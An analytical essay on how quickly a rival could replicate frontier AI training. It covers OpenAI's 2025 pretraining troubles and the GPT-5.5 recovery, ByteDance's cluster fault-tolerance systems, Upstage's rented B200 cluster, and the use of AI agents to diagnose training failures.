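Ordinary learning by doing cannot explain a 95 percent cut, from 200 people to 10. At Wright's rate of 20 percent per doubling, that would take more than 13 doublings of experience, or about 11,000 times as much as OpenAI had when it trained GPT-4, and the company had done only a few runs of that size. Most of the reduction must have come from better software and hardware, and Weights & Biases credits the systems that OpenAI built for GPT-4.5. Once a company has software that can train a model ten times larger, training the smaller one is fairly easy. The estimate also leaves out the many people who wrote that software and would presumably keep maintaining it.

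This is mostly encouraging for a would-be copier, because a rival that had the software would need to hire only a handful of people who knew how to use it. GPT-4 was about two years old when the team made its estimate, and repeating it had become much easier in that time. Hugging Face's estimate that two or three people could pretrain a model like Llama 3 suggests that pretraining had become easier for outsiders too. However, a copy of a two-year-old model is much less valuable than a copy of the latest one.

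OpenAI's experience helped it much less at the next scale up. The same people who thought a team of ten could now train GPT-4 found GPT-4.5 barely manageable. A leader therefore has the least practice at the largest scale, where a rival would most like to copy it. But it still has more practice than the rival, and it has people who know how the last system broke.

Comments by Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, support both views of the barrier. In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview on the Core Memory podcast, he called AI a shallow field. He tells newcomers that three to six months on a project, such as reproducing a known result, can get them to the frontier, though he thinks the last couple of years have added some depth. But he said that building a big model depends on many small engineering gains, such as faster routines and reliable arithmetic,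 and that without practice at finding them, a developer cannot scale to the number of chips OpenAI uses.

### Pretraining trouble in 2025

GPT-4.5 worked, but it was hard to sell. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Chen called it "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm." But Fortune (2025) reported that it cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and that OpenAI had not decided whether to keep offering it to developers. Altman said OpenAI had run out of chips and could not give it to all its paying subscribers at once.

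GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less computing power than GPT-4.5's, which would be the first such drop in the series.

Google then released Gemini 3 in November, and it beat OpenAI's models on nearly all the usual tests. Altman told his staff in a memo that Google had done excellent work, especially in pretraining. The Information, which first reported the memo, wrote that OpenAI had recently struggled with pretraining. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, some optimizations used in developing GPT-5 stopped working as the model got bigger. OpenAI was working on another model, code-named Shallotpeat, partly to fix bugs in its pretraining.

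The GPT-4.5 team had spent a year guarding against gains that disappear at full size. OpenAI may have skipped some of that testing in its hurry to release GPT-5, or the tests may have misled it. In either case the weakness was in the recipe, and running the cluster better would not have fixed it. A rival that stole a recipe that had already worked in a full-size run would avoid this problem, but one that stole OpenAI's unfinished work in mid-2025 could have copied the mistakes too.

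The harshest assessment came from the research firm SemiAnalysis, where Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that since GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading researchers had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run "that was broadly deployed for a new frontier model." The words "broadly deployed" are essential, because OpenAI did finish pretraining GPT-4.5 and released it. A model can train well and still fail this test if it is too expensive to offer widely. The article also argued in favor of Google's chips, and OpenAI's difficulties helped that argument.

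In his podcast interview, a few days after Gemini 3 came out, Chen said that he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had spent the previous six months "building that muscle of pre-training" and putting together a "superstar team." He was confident that OpenAI could now compete with Gemini 3 on pretraining. That effort suggests OpenAI's pretraining skill had probably not been in good shape. But "building that muscle" could mean either recovering an old skill or developing a new one for larger models, so it is not an admission that OpenAI had forgotten anything.

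### Lost skill or a change of plan?

If OpenAI did forget, disuse is unlikely to be the main reason. Preparation for GPT-4.5 took about a year, so training probably began around the spring of 2024 and went on for months. Chen's effort began around the end of May 2025, at most about a year after that training ended. Even if nobody at OpenAI had done any pretraining in that year, forgetting at Lockheed's rate would have raised the cost of the next unit on Wright's curve by only about 17 percent, which would hardly stop a company from producing a good model.

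Moving people to other work is a more likely cause. Lockheed lost experience when it reassigned workers within the plant, even when nobody left. OpenAI had spent two years putting increasing effort into reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. That work is mostly part of post-training, the stage after pretraining. If strong pretraining researchers moved to it, OpenAI would still have employed them but would no longer have used their knowledge on the big runs. Chen's remark about putting together a team fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence.

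The shift to reasoning could also explain much of the record without any loss of skill. Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its rough example, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now cut pretraining to $20 million without spending more on post-training. Using these methods on a model as big as GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments and more data, and competitors were pressing OpenAI to release something soon. Training a smaller model therefore made sense, however good OpenAI was at large runs.

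Accounts differ on whether OpenAI turned to reasoning before or after it had trouble with pretraining. Chen says the company bet on reasoning more than two years before the interview, when pretraining was going very well. The Decoder says trouble with pretraining pushed the company towards reasoning. Both could be partly right if OpenAI started the research early and moved most of its resources to it later, when pretraining disappointed.

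OpenAI was short of computing power, but probably not for pretraining. In the April 2025 video, the GPT-4.5 team said that data, rather than computing power, now limited the best models they could make. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5's final run was smaller even though the budget was much larger. Chen said OpenAI used more of its research computing for exploration than for training the finished models.

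A year later Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company would not have enough computing power even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, according to a transcript on Versolexis. He was talking about the computing power needed for everything OpenAI wanted to offer its users. Such a shortage discourages a company from training a giant model, which would be too expensive to run for hundreds of millions of people, but it doesn't make the training harder.

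Departures are the hardest cause to assess. Roytburg (2025) describes how Meta tried to hire OpenAI's researchers with signing bonuses of $100 million. Chen says that before Meta hired anyone from OpenAI, it approached half of his direct reports, and all of them declined. He has an obvious interest in playing down the losses, but the timing partly supports him, since Meta's campaign began in mid-2025, too late to have caused much of the trouble with GPT-5. Earlier departures, such as that of co-founder Ilya Sutskever in 2024, fit the dates better, but their effect on pretraining is guesswork.

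Some later departures probably did little harm to pretraining. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reports that researchers who did not work on large language models often had their requests for computing power refused or cut. People who left for that reason were mostly not training the main models.

The change of plan probably explains most of what happened, including why OpenAI did not follow GPT-4.5 with a larger model. It does not explain the bugs or the optimizations that failed at full scale. Pretraining had not reached a general limit, since Google was improving its models through pretraining at the same time. OpenAI had probably lost some of its skill while it focused on other work, but the evidence for a large loss is weak.

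### How long the recovery took

The clearest sign of recovery was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on April 23, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* reports that it was the first release since GPT-4.5 with a completely new base model, the model that pretraining produces before any later training. OpenAI had released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 in less than a year without fully retraining a base model.

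GPT-5.5 also avoided GPT-4.5's main commercial weakness. OpenAI said that it produced each token as quickly as GPT-5.4 and usually needed fewer tokens for the same task. It scored 82.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of complicated command-line work, and OpenAI reported improvements over GPT-5.4 on that and several other tests. Post-training also affects those scores, so they don't isolate how much of the gain came from the new base model. Shortly before the release, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that the model, code-named Spud, was a "new pre-train" with two years of research behind it. If so, some of the work dates to 2024, and OpenAI never entirely stopped working on pretraining.

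In July 2026 SemiAnalysis told its clients that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems and was working on a much larger model, code-named Doug. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart et al., 2026) repeated this in August. The article also put Google's chances of ever again having the best model at basically zero, but in October the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first. The firm's confident statements about who can train models, including the favorable one about OpenAI, should therefore be treated with some caution.

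OpenAI had announced its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, by September, around the time of Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. In November Artificial Analysis ranked an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, above Google's newest release, Gemini 4 Neon. By then OpenAI was plainly competitive again. Epoch AI had predicted a year earlier that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and a much larger model was in development in July, which fits that prediction. But Astra's ranking is weaker evidence about pretraining than GPT-5.5's new base, because GPT-5 had already done well with a smaller training run.

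The length of the recovery depends on where one starts and stops counting.

| From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Start of Chen's pretraining effort (about May 2025) | Chen says OpenAI can match Gemini 3 (November 2025) | 6 |
| Start of Chen's pretraining effort (about May 2025) | Release of GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 11 |
| Release of GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Release of GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 14 |
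| Release of GPT-4o (May 2024) | Release of GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 23 |

The 11-month figure is the most useful for estimating how long a company takes to rebuild the skill. The 6-month figure relies on what an executive said about unreleased models just after a competitor had embarrassed OpenAI. The two longer periods include time when OpenAI was working on reasoning and had no urgent need for a new base model. Even the 11-month figure may be slightly too high, since it includes post-training and safety testing.

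This was much faster than the forgetting model Benkard applied to Lockheed would predict. With 4 percent forgetting a month, a firm that returns to its old rate of production recovers only about a fifth of its lost experience in six months and about a third in eleven. Either OpenAI had not lost much, or a company that puts its best people on a problem can relearn much faster than one that just resumes its usual work. Hatch and Mowery's finding that deliberate engineering drives learning in chipmaking makes the second explanation plausible.

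A rival with a stolen recipe might take longer than OpenAI's 11 months, because it would have to find its own clusters and staff. OpenAI still had its code, its records, access to enormous clusters and many of the people who had trained GPT-4.5. But OpenAI spent part of that time repairing the recipe, and a rival that had stolen a good one could skip that work.

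## ByteDance: a follower that built its own experience

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, began training very large language models later than OpenAI and Google. It has published a series of papers on how it kept its clusters running. The papers include enough dates to estimate how long a follower with its own chips and no stolen files takes to learn to do this.

ByteDance had already run big clusters for years, but many jobs shared them, and a typical earlier model needed only tens or hundreds of chips. By April 2023 its cloud service was offering a platform for training models with billions of parameters, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Volcano Engine unveils cloud products to support Chinese AI startups* (2023). The new difficulty was running a single job that filled a cluster of 10,000 chips.

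In 2023 ByteDance's engineers still found broken machines largely by hand. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) covers seven months of that year, when the largest jobs used more than 10,000 chips. Jobs had two faults a day on average. Engineers from several teams searched logs and ran tests to find the machine responsible, which took over half an hour on average and sometimes days. ByteDance then built a detector, also called Minder, which compares the machines in a job. They all do nearly the same work, so a machine whose readings stay different from the rest is probably faulty. The detector identifies it in 3.6 seconds on average, though about one in ten of its alarms is wrong.

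### MegaScale

*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the software ByteDance used for these jobs and built on Megatron-LM, an open-source training program. The paper's two main results come from different jobs. One is a speed test on 12,288 chips with a model of 175 billion parameters. ByteDance's software reached a model FLOPs utilization of 55.2 percent, compared with 41.2 percent for Megatron-LM. At that speed, the chips would process 300 billion tokens in less than two days, so the test provides little evidence about whether ByteDance could keep a job running for months.

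The other result comes from a production run that used more than 10,000 chips for several weeks and restarted over 100 times. The software detected and fixed more than 90 percent of the faults automatically, taking less than 10 minutes on average to find the problem and up to 15 more to regain the lost progress. Effective training took up over 90 percent of the run's time, about the same share as in Meta's Llama 3 run.

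Someone who stole the code would have got nearly all of the extra speed. In a smaller test on 256 chips, ByteDance's changes raised utilization from 47.7 to 65.3 percent. Letting chips compute while they exchanged data added 6.2 percentage points, changes to the model's design added 5.6, larger batches of data added 3.0, and faster routines and minor fixes added the rest. ByteDance's program and the standard one ran on the same tuned network, so none of this gain came from the wiring. Software changes alone also made restarts faster, cutting the time to connect 2,048 chips from 1,047 seconds with the standard program to under 5.

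Other problems were specific to the site. About one machine in 200 was clearly slower than the rest but passed ordinary tests. Some network connections kept dropping for a few seconds at a time, which the engineers traced to poor links between network cards, cables and switches.

They also found that the job gradually slowed down, partly because the program paused at irregular moments to clear unused memory. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied 3,079 ByteDance jobs from January to May 2024 and found the same pauses in many of them. Identifying the cause had therefore not removed it from every team's code. Slow workers of one kind or another had made 42.5 percent of the jobs at least 10 percent slower, a loss that effective training time does not capture. Uneven division of the work among chips was a major cause,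 while faulty machines were a minor one.

### What the ByteRobust figures cover

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the next system, ByteRobust. In three months it identified 38,236 explicit failures, which leave a clue such as an error message, and 5,948 implicit ones, such as a job that freezes without reporting anything.

These counts cover all 778,135 language-model jobs on ByteDance's platform, so there was about one failure for every 18 jobs. Most of the jobs must have been small. Many of the failures did not involve AI chips, since over a fifth of all recorded incidents came from ordinary processors that were overloaded or out of memory. A table in the same paper lists slightly more failures, 39,687 explicit and 6,096 implicit, perhaps because it includes some that the system missed. It also lists 9,582 restarts that engineers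 made on purpose to change code or data.

The 97 percent effective training time comes from a single job, which trained a model with more than 70 billion parameters on 9,600 chips for three months. That job had 175 incidents, including 20 deliberate restarts. A second job trained a larger mixture-of-experts model on the same cluster for a month and had 125 incidents, including 31 deliberate restarts. Excluding deliberate restarts, the two jobs had about 1.4 and 2.6 incidents per 1,000 server-days. Both rates may be too low, because the incident list seems to leave out failures that went away when the software restarted the job.

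*Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) cites more than 3,000 interruptions a week for a cluster of 100,000 chips. This figure is probably ByteRobust's platform-wide total divided by 13 weeks. It equals 34 interruptions per 1,000 server-days, more than 20 times the rate in the three-month job, so using it to predict how often a big training run stops would greatly exaggerate the difficulty.

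The 97 percent figure is also a high point. It slipped later in the job, when the team first used new, buggy code for training on long documents and the cluster was failing more often. The mixture-of-experts job did somewhat worse throughout, which Wan and colleagues attribute to its many custom-written parts.

Going from 90 to 97 percent saves about a week on a three-month job. ByteDance gained more by making the code faster while the jobs were running. It began both jobs with a simple version of the training code and kept replacing it. By the end, model FLOPs utilization was 1.25 times its starting level in the first job and 1.58 times in the second. As with GPT-4.5, code stolen at the end of the run would have been much more useful than code stolen at the beginning.

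### How ByteRobust deals with a fault

ByteRobust removes suspect machines quickly and leaves engineers to find the exact fault later, because thousands of chips sit idle during a long investigation.

The software starts with live checks that do not disturb training. It checks the network every 30 seconds, the chips every 10 and each server's operating system every 2. If a chip is missing, it removes the server at once. If a network connection drops, it waits for a second alert within five minutes, since connections often recover. It also monitors the training itself and reacts if, for example, the loss jumps fivefold.

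If a job crashes and the live checks have not found the cause, ByteRobust rules out possible causes one by one. It first tests the chips and the connections between them. If everything passes, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job. If the job fails again, it undoes the engineers' latest code changes. If that doesn't help either, it looks for a machine that is computing wrong numbers without reporting an error.

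This last search takes two rounds. In the paper's example, 24 machines numbered 0 to 23 form six groups of four, and each group reruns a small version of the job. The fault appears in the group with machines 12 to 15. The machines then form six new groups, each taking every sixth machine, and the fault appears in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 was in both groups, so the software removes it.

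In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 chips, ByteRobust needed the two-round search for only about 1 percent of failures. Removing a machine after a live check fixed 33 percent, restarting fixed 23 percent, and undoing code changes fixed 9 percent.

A frozen job needs a different method because every machine appears to be stuck. ByteRobust records which function each process is running and groups the processes that match. It treats the largest groups as healthy and looks for what the remaining processes have in common. Usually they belong to one set of machines that pass work along a chain, and ByteRobust removes the whole set. In a job on 9,600 chips, that can mean removing eight machines when only one or two are faulty. In one case it removed six machines, and the job carried on while engineers spent several days testing them. They found defective chips in two.

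Spare machines that have already passed their tests and loaded the software then take over almost immediately. When engineers change only the code, the machines stay in place, which cuts the restart time on a 16,384-chip cluster from 768 seconds to 65. Changes that are not urgent wait up to a day for the next failure, so they add almost no extra time.

ByteRobust also saves a checkpoint after every training step, both in the server's own memory and on a second server, and this slows training by less than 1 percent. The second server is always outside the group of servers that might be removed together with the first, so the backup survives. Because saving slows training so little, an operator hardly needs to work out the best interval between checkpoints from the cluster's failure rate.

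### What the failure records are for

Some of these choices, most clearly the number of spare machines, depend on records that only an operator collects. ByteDance estimates from past data how likely a machine is to fail on a given day, and keeps enough spares to cover 99 percent of days. For 1,024 machines that means four spares, which fits a daily failure rate of about 0.12 percent per machine. If a rival's machines failed twice as often, it would need seven by the same formula. A rival without records could keep ten, about 1 percent of its cluster, so in this case a little extra hardware can make up for the missing experience.

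Alarm thresholds are harder to replace with money. According to Deng and colleagues, the later tool Mycroft raises an alarm when network speed falls by half, because a fall of a fifth can be normal. It counts a chip as slow if the chip starts or finishes more than a second after the others. These thresholds came from practice, but they are now published, so a rival can start with them and adjust. Removing whole groups of machines depends on a similar lesson, that usually only one or two machines have failed at a time.

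Pretraining rules do not work for every kind of job. Chen and colleagues tried ByteRobust on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. In pretraining, an idle chip suggests a fault, but in reinforcement learning it may only be waiting for results from a search engine. In a test on 256 chips with frequent, deliberately introduced faults, ByteRobust kept effective training time at 60 percent, while a system designed for this stage kept it above 80 percent. The new system still uses the pretraining rule for the chips that do the training, so part of the old experience was useful.

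### How long ByteDance took

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Some jobs use more than 10,000 chips, and engineers find faults by hand |
| September 2023 | A cluster with more than 10,000 Ampere chips is in service, and ByteDance is building clusters with newer Hopper chips |
| By November 2023 | Minder is in use |
| February 2024 | The MegaScale paper reports over 90 percent effective training time |
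| October 2024 | Mycroft goes into use |
| By about October 2024 | ByteRobust is in use |
| October 2025 | The ByteRobust paper reports up to 97 percent on 9,600 Hopper chips |

The papers don't give the date of ByteDance's first job on 10,000 chips. If it was in 2023, the company took at most about 14 months to pass 90 percent, and possibly only a few months. Reaching 97 percent took at most 25 months from September 2023, and probably less, because the three-month job must have ended before the paper came out. One to two years is a reasonable estimate for the whole process, although ByteDance might have started before 2023. During that time it also moved to a new generation of chips, and its earlier experience evidently still applied.

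Another team improved faster. *SIGMA* (2025) gives monthly figures for a cluster of newly introduced AI chips. Between March and July, the longest time a job ran before failing rose from 24 hours to 80, and the share of chips available for work rose from 86 to 98 percent. Software handled 43 percent of hardware failures without human help in the first month, 88 percent in the second and 98 percent in the fifth. Early hardware faults may explain part of the improvement, but the figures suggest that a team can do much of this learning in months.

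ByteDance's record shows how long the company took to master one size of cluster. The largest language-model jobs in these papers stayed at about 10,000 chips, while Meta had reached similar effective training time on 32,000. If each failure wasted the same amount of time and failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a 3 percent loss of training time on 9,600 chips would become 10 percent on 32,000.

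### What a rival can take from the papers

The paper gives the order of the checks, the two-round search, many of the thresholds and the rule for placing backups, but a reader still has to write the software. ByteRobust's main parts total about 40,000 lines of code, which a capable team could probably reproduce within a year. Someone who stole the code would avoid most of that work, but would have to replace the internal scheduler and database the code relies on.

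The papers help less with faults that the software cannot resolve. In one case ByteDance needed more than eight hours of testing to find machines producing wrong numbers. Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70 percent of such faults. Even with ByteRobust, jobs whose calculations produced invalid numbers took 71 minutes on average to fix, compared with a minute and a half for the most common chip errors.

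ByteDance has also kept many of the people who do this work. Haibin Lin, Yanghua Peng and Xin Liu co-wrote the MegaScale paper, the ByteRobust paper and Xue, Chen and colleagues' *MegaScale-Omni* (2026), which describes a system for training models on text, images and sound together. Two engineers thanked in the MegaScale paper became lead authors of the ByteRobust paper. This continuity probably limited forgetting and helped when the work changed. The 2026 system keeps the established methods for the language part of the model and adds new ones for images and sound. A rival can't copy a team that has worked together for years, although it can use the papers to identify people to try to hire.

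A rival could also manage without most of this. Suppose it had two failures a day, as ByteDance's three-month job did, and each took 40 minutes to diagnose by hand and another 20 to restart and recover lost work. It would lose two hours a day, or about 8 percent of its time, and finish the same job roughly five days later than ByteDance did. The delay would be longer on a larger cluster, or if the rival ran into a few of the faults that once took ByteDance's engineers days to find.

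## Buying operating experience from cloud providers and hardware vendors

ByteDance wrote its own cluster software and kept the engineers who wrote it. A company in a hurry can instead rent a cluster, along with people who already know how to run one. Renting did not help Meta much in 2021, when it trained OPT-175B on chips rented from Microsoft and lost about half of its cluster time. It worked better for the Korean company Upstage, which trained the 102-billion-parameter model Solar Open in the second half of 2025 on a cluster that it ran jointly with four suppliers. Lablup, one of the suppliers, describes the run in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), and Upstage describes it in its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026).

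### One training run, five organizations

The cluster had 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips in 63 servers, 60 for training and three as spares. SK Telecom, a phone company, handled cloud operations. Nvidia supplied the hardware and helped diagnose faults in its drivers, and VAST Data supplied the shared storage. Lablup's software assigned jobs to servers, monitored them and restarted them after failures. That left Upstage to work on the model, the data and the training code. The work was part of a Korean government program to develop the country's own AI models.

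The B200 was new, and the job stopped often. In 1,294 hours of training, 23 runs ended abnormally, or 7.1 per 1,000 server-days, nearly twice the rate for Llama 3. Engineers probably stopped some of those runs deliberately, in which case the true failure rate was lower. On average, each stop lost about an hour of work, and reloading the model and data took another half hour. Jobs using 60 servers occupied the cluster 96.6 percent of the time. After these losses, effective training time was at most about 94 percent, and probably less, because many jobs failed before training began.

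That is a respectable result, but 504 chips is a small cluster. For most of the run, the job saved a checkpoint every 2 hours and 13 minutes. With the same rate of stops per chip, a job on 16,384 chips would halt about every hour and 40 minutes, so most stops would come before it saved its next checkpoint. A buyer at that scale would need much faster recovery than Upstage had.

### The eight-hour start

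The most instructive fault appeared only at full size. Tests on two to four servers ran normally, but when Upstage started a job on 60, the servers spent more than eight hours loading data, which should have taken minutes, before they could begin training.

No organization could explain the delay from its own measurements. Upstage could see from its logs only that the job was slow to start. Each server was receiving 4 to 10 gigabytes a second from storage, which looked normal. The teams then lined up measurements from the training program, the scheduler, the network and the storage system on a single timeline. Upstage's program was supposed to read long, continuous stretches of data, but the storage system was receiving small, scattered requests. Sixty servers were sending these requests at once, which overwhelmed the part of the storage system that keeps track of files.

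Upstage changed its code so that each worker opened only the files it needed. The partners also changed how the storage system deleted files and fetched data in advance. Together, these changes cut the loading time to under eight minutes.

Lablup concludes that no single team could have isolated the cause, and that tests on a few servers cannot reveal this kind of problem. The second claim is hard to dispute, but the first is less certain because Upstage attributes the whole improvement to its own change in how the program loaded files and does not mention the storage settings. Lablup also sells monitoring software, so it has a commercial interest in these conclusions. The two accounts are compatible if Upstage used the shared timeline to work out what to change.

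At a company like Meta, which builds its own tools, the people who run the network, the storage and the training code work for the same employer, so they can share data more easily. A company that buys these services separately has to persuade its suppliers to pool their measurements, and has to show them how its own program behaves.

### Bad servers and automatic restarts

Over 73 days and 224 jobs, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the cases in which a server was left out of a large job. If the scheduler had left servers out at random, any three would have accounted for about 5 percent. Most of these exclusions were deliberate. Operators who distrusted a server gave it a small job, which kept the scheduler from using it in the large one. The figure therefore reflects suspected as well as confirmed faults.

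Meta found a similar concentration in its "lemon nodes," but it had a systematic way to identify them. Nobody recorded the speed of each training step on the Korean cluster, so the operators noticed a slow server only when one job ran more slowly than another.

Keeping suspect servers busy also used up the spares. With three suspect servers set aside, exactly 60 remained, and one more failure could prevent the job from restarting.

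When a job failed, Lablup's software waited ten minutes and tried again. It made 12 series of attempts, four of which got training going again. Lablup compares this 33 percent success rate with 12.5 percent for jobs that people started by hand, but acknowledges that a series has several chances to succeed. Counting each retry separately reverses the result, since only 4 of 61 retries succeeded, or less than 7 percent. Without one series that failed 30 times in a row, the rate per retry is about the same as for jobs started by hand.

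Automation helped mainly because it worked at night and on weekends. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when the software recovered the job and 3.3 hours when people did, though the first figure comes from only four recoveries. Most of the unsuccessful series of restarts involved software or network faults that restarting could not fix. In another case, servers could not rejoin the cluster after a repair because nobody had renewed their licenses, and the software kept retrying for hours.

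ByteDance's system was already well beyond this a year earlier. Upstage bought a competent service, but it was well behind the best in-house systems.

### What providers have to sell

A large provider sees far more hardware faults than any one customer. In *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back*, Vashishtha (2026) describes how his team updates the firmware and drivers on tens of thousands of machines. Before releasing an update, the team tests it for several days under heavy load and switches test machines between the old and new versions 20 times to check that upgrading and rolling back both work. The update then takes about two weeks to reach every region.

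One update lowered the chips' power limit so that a full rack would stay within its power budget. It passed every test of the individual parts but made a standard training job 5 percent slower. Another update seemed to be breaking machines, but a fault the team already knew about had frozen them for hours. A developer with a single cluster would probably have first met both problems during its own training run.

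Some providers are less careful. Willison (2024) quotes Yi Tay, who left Google to co-found the AI startup Reka and had to bargain with many vendors for clusters. Tay said some of the clusters had only annoying problems that a few hours of engineering could solve, while others were "totally unusable" and would "fail every few hours."

The quality of providers still varied widely a year and a half later. For *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025), the research firm SemiAnalysis rated 84 providers and interviewed more than 140 customers. It awarded medals at four levels to 37 of the providers, but only one received the highest and five the second highest. About half of the 37 received the lowest medal, and SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* found that in this group support was often inconsistent or the network had gaps. An inexperienced buyer may also struggle to tell a good provider from a bad one, although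 published ratings now help.

How much operating experience a company can buy also depends on the chip. Among providers that offered both Nvidia and AMD chips, SemiAnalysis found the AMD service much worse. It often lacked detailed monitoring and health checks that repair faults automatically. A rival that can't get Nvidia's chips would therefore have less experience to buy.

Better providers can deliver a cluster that they have already run hard for days to expose weak parts. CoreWeave quotes SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel in its marketing as saying that its automatic checks catch unstable network links and silent data corruption.

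Contracts guarantee less than that. Spheron, another cloud vendor, quotes SemiAnalysis on the terms for racks of 72 Nvidia chips in 18 servers. The strongest terms require each server to be available 99 percent of the time, and 16 of the 18 to be available together 95 percent of the time.

Even a 99 percent availability guarantee is weak for a job that needs every server at once. If 60 servers are each available 99 percent of the time and fail independently, all 60 are available only 55 percent of the time. With three spares, at least 60 of the 63 are available 99.6 percent of the time. A few working spares therefore help a buyer more than a slightly better guarantee, as long as the spares aren't servers already suspected of being unreliable. An availability guarantee also may not cover a server that is running but slow.

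A buyer can at least start quickly. Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia opened a new cloud in Munich in February 2026. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), a German project began training a model there on March 24, using up to 512 B200 chips, and finished 50 days later. The developers do not give failure counts, so this is evidence of how soon a customer can begin on a new cluster, but little evidence of how smoothly the training went.

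### What stays with the developer

Upstage saved the most time by improving its own training code, which raised the speed of each chip from 4,000 to 7,200 tokens a second. At the higher speed, 480 chips would take about 66 days to process the 19.7 trillion tokens in Upstage's training data, compared with 119 days at the lower speed. That difference of more than seven weeks is far larger than the few days the cluster lost to failures.

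| Change | Gain in speed over the previous step |
|---|---|
| Keep most communication within groups of ten servers | 26.5% |
| Skip steps that this setup did not need | 14.5% |
| Fix a calculation that left later steps in a slow number format | 13.7% |
| Install a newer version of PyTorch | 11.3% |
| Limit the number of tokens in one operation | 5.8% |
| Speed up another routine | 3.3% |

The fix with the largest gain addressed another problem that appeared only at scale. Going from 16 to 60 servers had cut each chip's speed by 22 percent because the servers spent too long exchanging data. The limit on tokens dealt with unstable gradients (the signals that determine how training adjusts the model) and, as a side effect, sped up training.

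Someone who stole Upstage's code would get all of these gains, at least on the same kind of chip. A later buyer would get some of them without doing the same work, because PyTorch's maintainers have since fixed several of the underlying problems. Upstage did much of this work because it was using the B200 so soon after its release.

Lablup says its software leaves saving checkpoints and dealing with a diverging loss to the developer's training program. Under this division, Upstage saved checkpoints less often than was ideal. Given the cluster's failure rate, a standard formula gives a best interval of about 45 minutes, a third of the interval Upstage used for most of the run. The longer interval wasted less than 1 percent of the cluster's time, or about nine hours. In the last phase, the interval was much closer to the best value.

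Misjudging other questions could cost far more, such as whether bad data is harming the model or whether to stop a run that looks disappointing. A provider with a hundred customers can learn which cables fail and which firmware freezes, because it sees the same parts in every cluster. But it usually has no reason to look at a customer's loss curve, and customers would hardly want it to share what it saw. OpenAI's engineers learned from their own runs which alarming signals to ignore, and Meta may have lacked this judgment with Behemoth. A rival would have to acquire it by hiring people who have it or by training models itself.

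It could leave the rest to suppliers for years. In July 2026, half a year after Solar Open, Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) presented a model with 250 billion parameters, nearly two and a half times as large. Upstage had still not taken over the operations itself, and the report's acknowledgments thank Lablup for building and operating the clusters.

### AI agents as operators

A rival may also be able to replace some of the on-call engineers with AI agents, programs in which a language model reads logs, runs commands and decides what to do next. Leading developers already use them. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) that its researchers used the Codex coding agent to monitor and debug that model's training run, but it gives no figures for how much time this saved.

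Agents have made the most progress in diagnosis. In early trials with *ARGUS* (2026), a monitoring system for clusters of more than 10,000 chips, agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few minutes, though engineers still had to confirm the cause. *SIGMA* describes agents that look for servers whose readings differ from the others', much as ByteDance's Minder does, and then write new rules for detecting the same fault. These agents may partly explain why its cluster improved so quickly, but the system also had ordinary automation.

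Agents can carry out training jobs as well. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied 1,338 attempts in which agents prepared data, trained a small existing model further and tested the result. The agents reliably completed the whole process and improved the model on all seven benchmarks, so executing the plan was no longer their main limitation. In *AutoRL* (2026), agents supervise a reinforcement learning run in progress. Four watch for trouble, three propose changes and criticize one another's proposals, and another applies the chosen change, if possible without stopping the run.

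AI agents can make basic mistakes when running training jobs. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent started a job that crashed. The log stopped updating at 12:57 p.m., and that evening the agent checked it at least six times, noticed that the time had not changed, and decided that the output was probably just delayed. Models have improved a great deal since that test in February, so today's best agents may well avoid this error.

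Newer work on other kinds of computer systems shows a subtler weakness. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 investigations of faults in online services and found that agents often named the right component without correctly tracing how the fault had spread from it. Palcuie (2026) reports a similar problem in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, based on his work as a reliability engineer at Anthropic. He finds Claude superhuman at reading logs but says it still confuses correlation with causation.

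For that reason, many teams let an agent investigate and a person decide. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when a model's answers to users were stalling. The agent ruled out competing explanations and produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on call chose what to do. About 97 percent of the agent's actions only read information, so they could do no damage.

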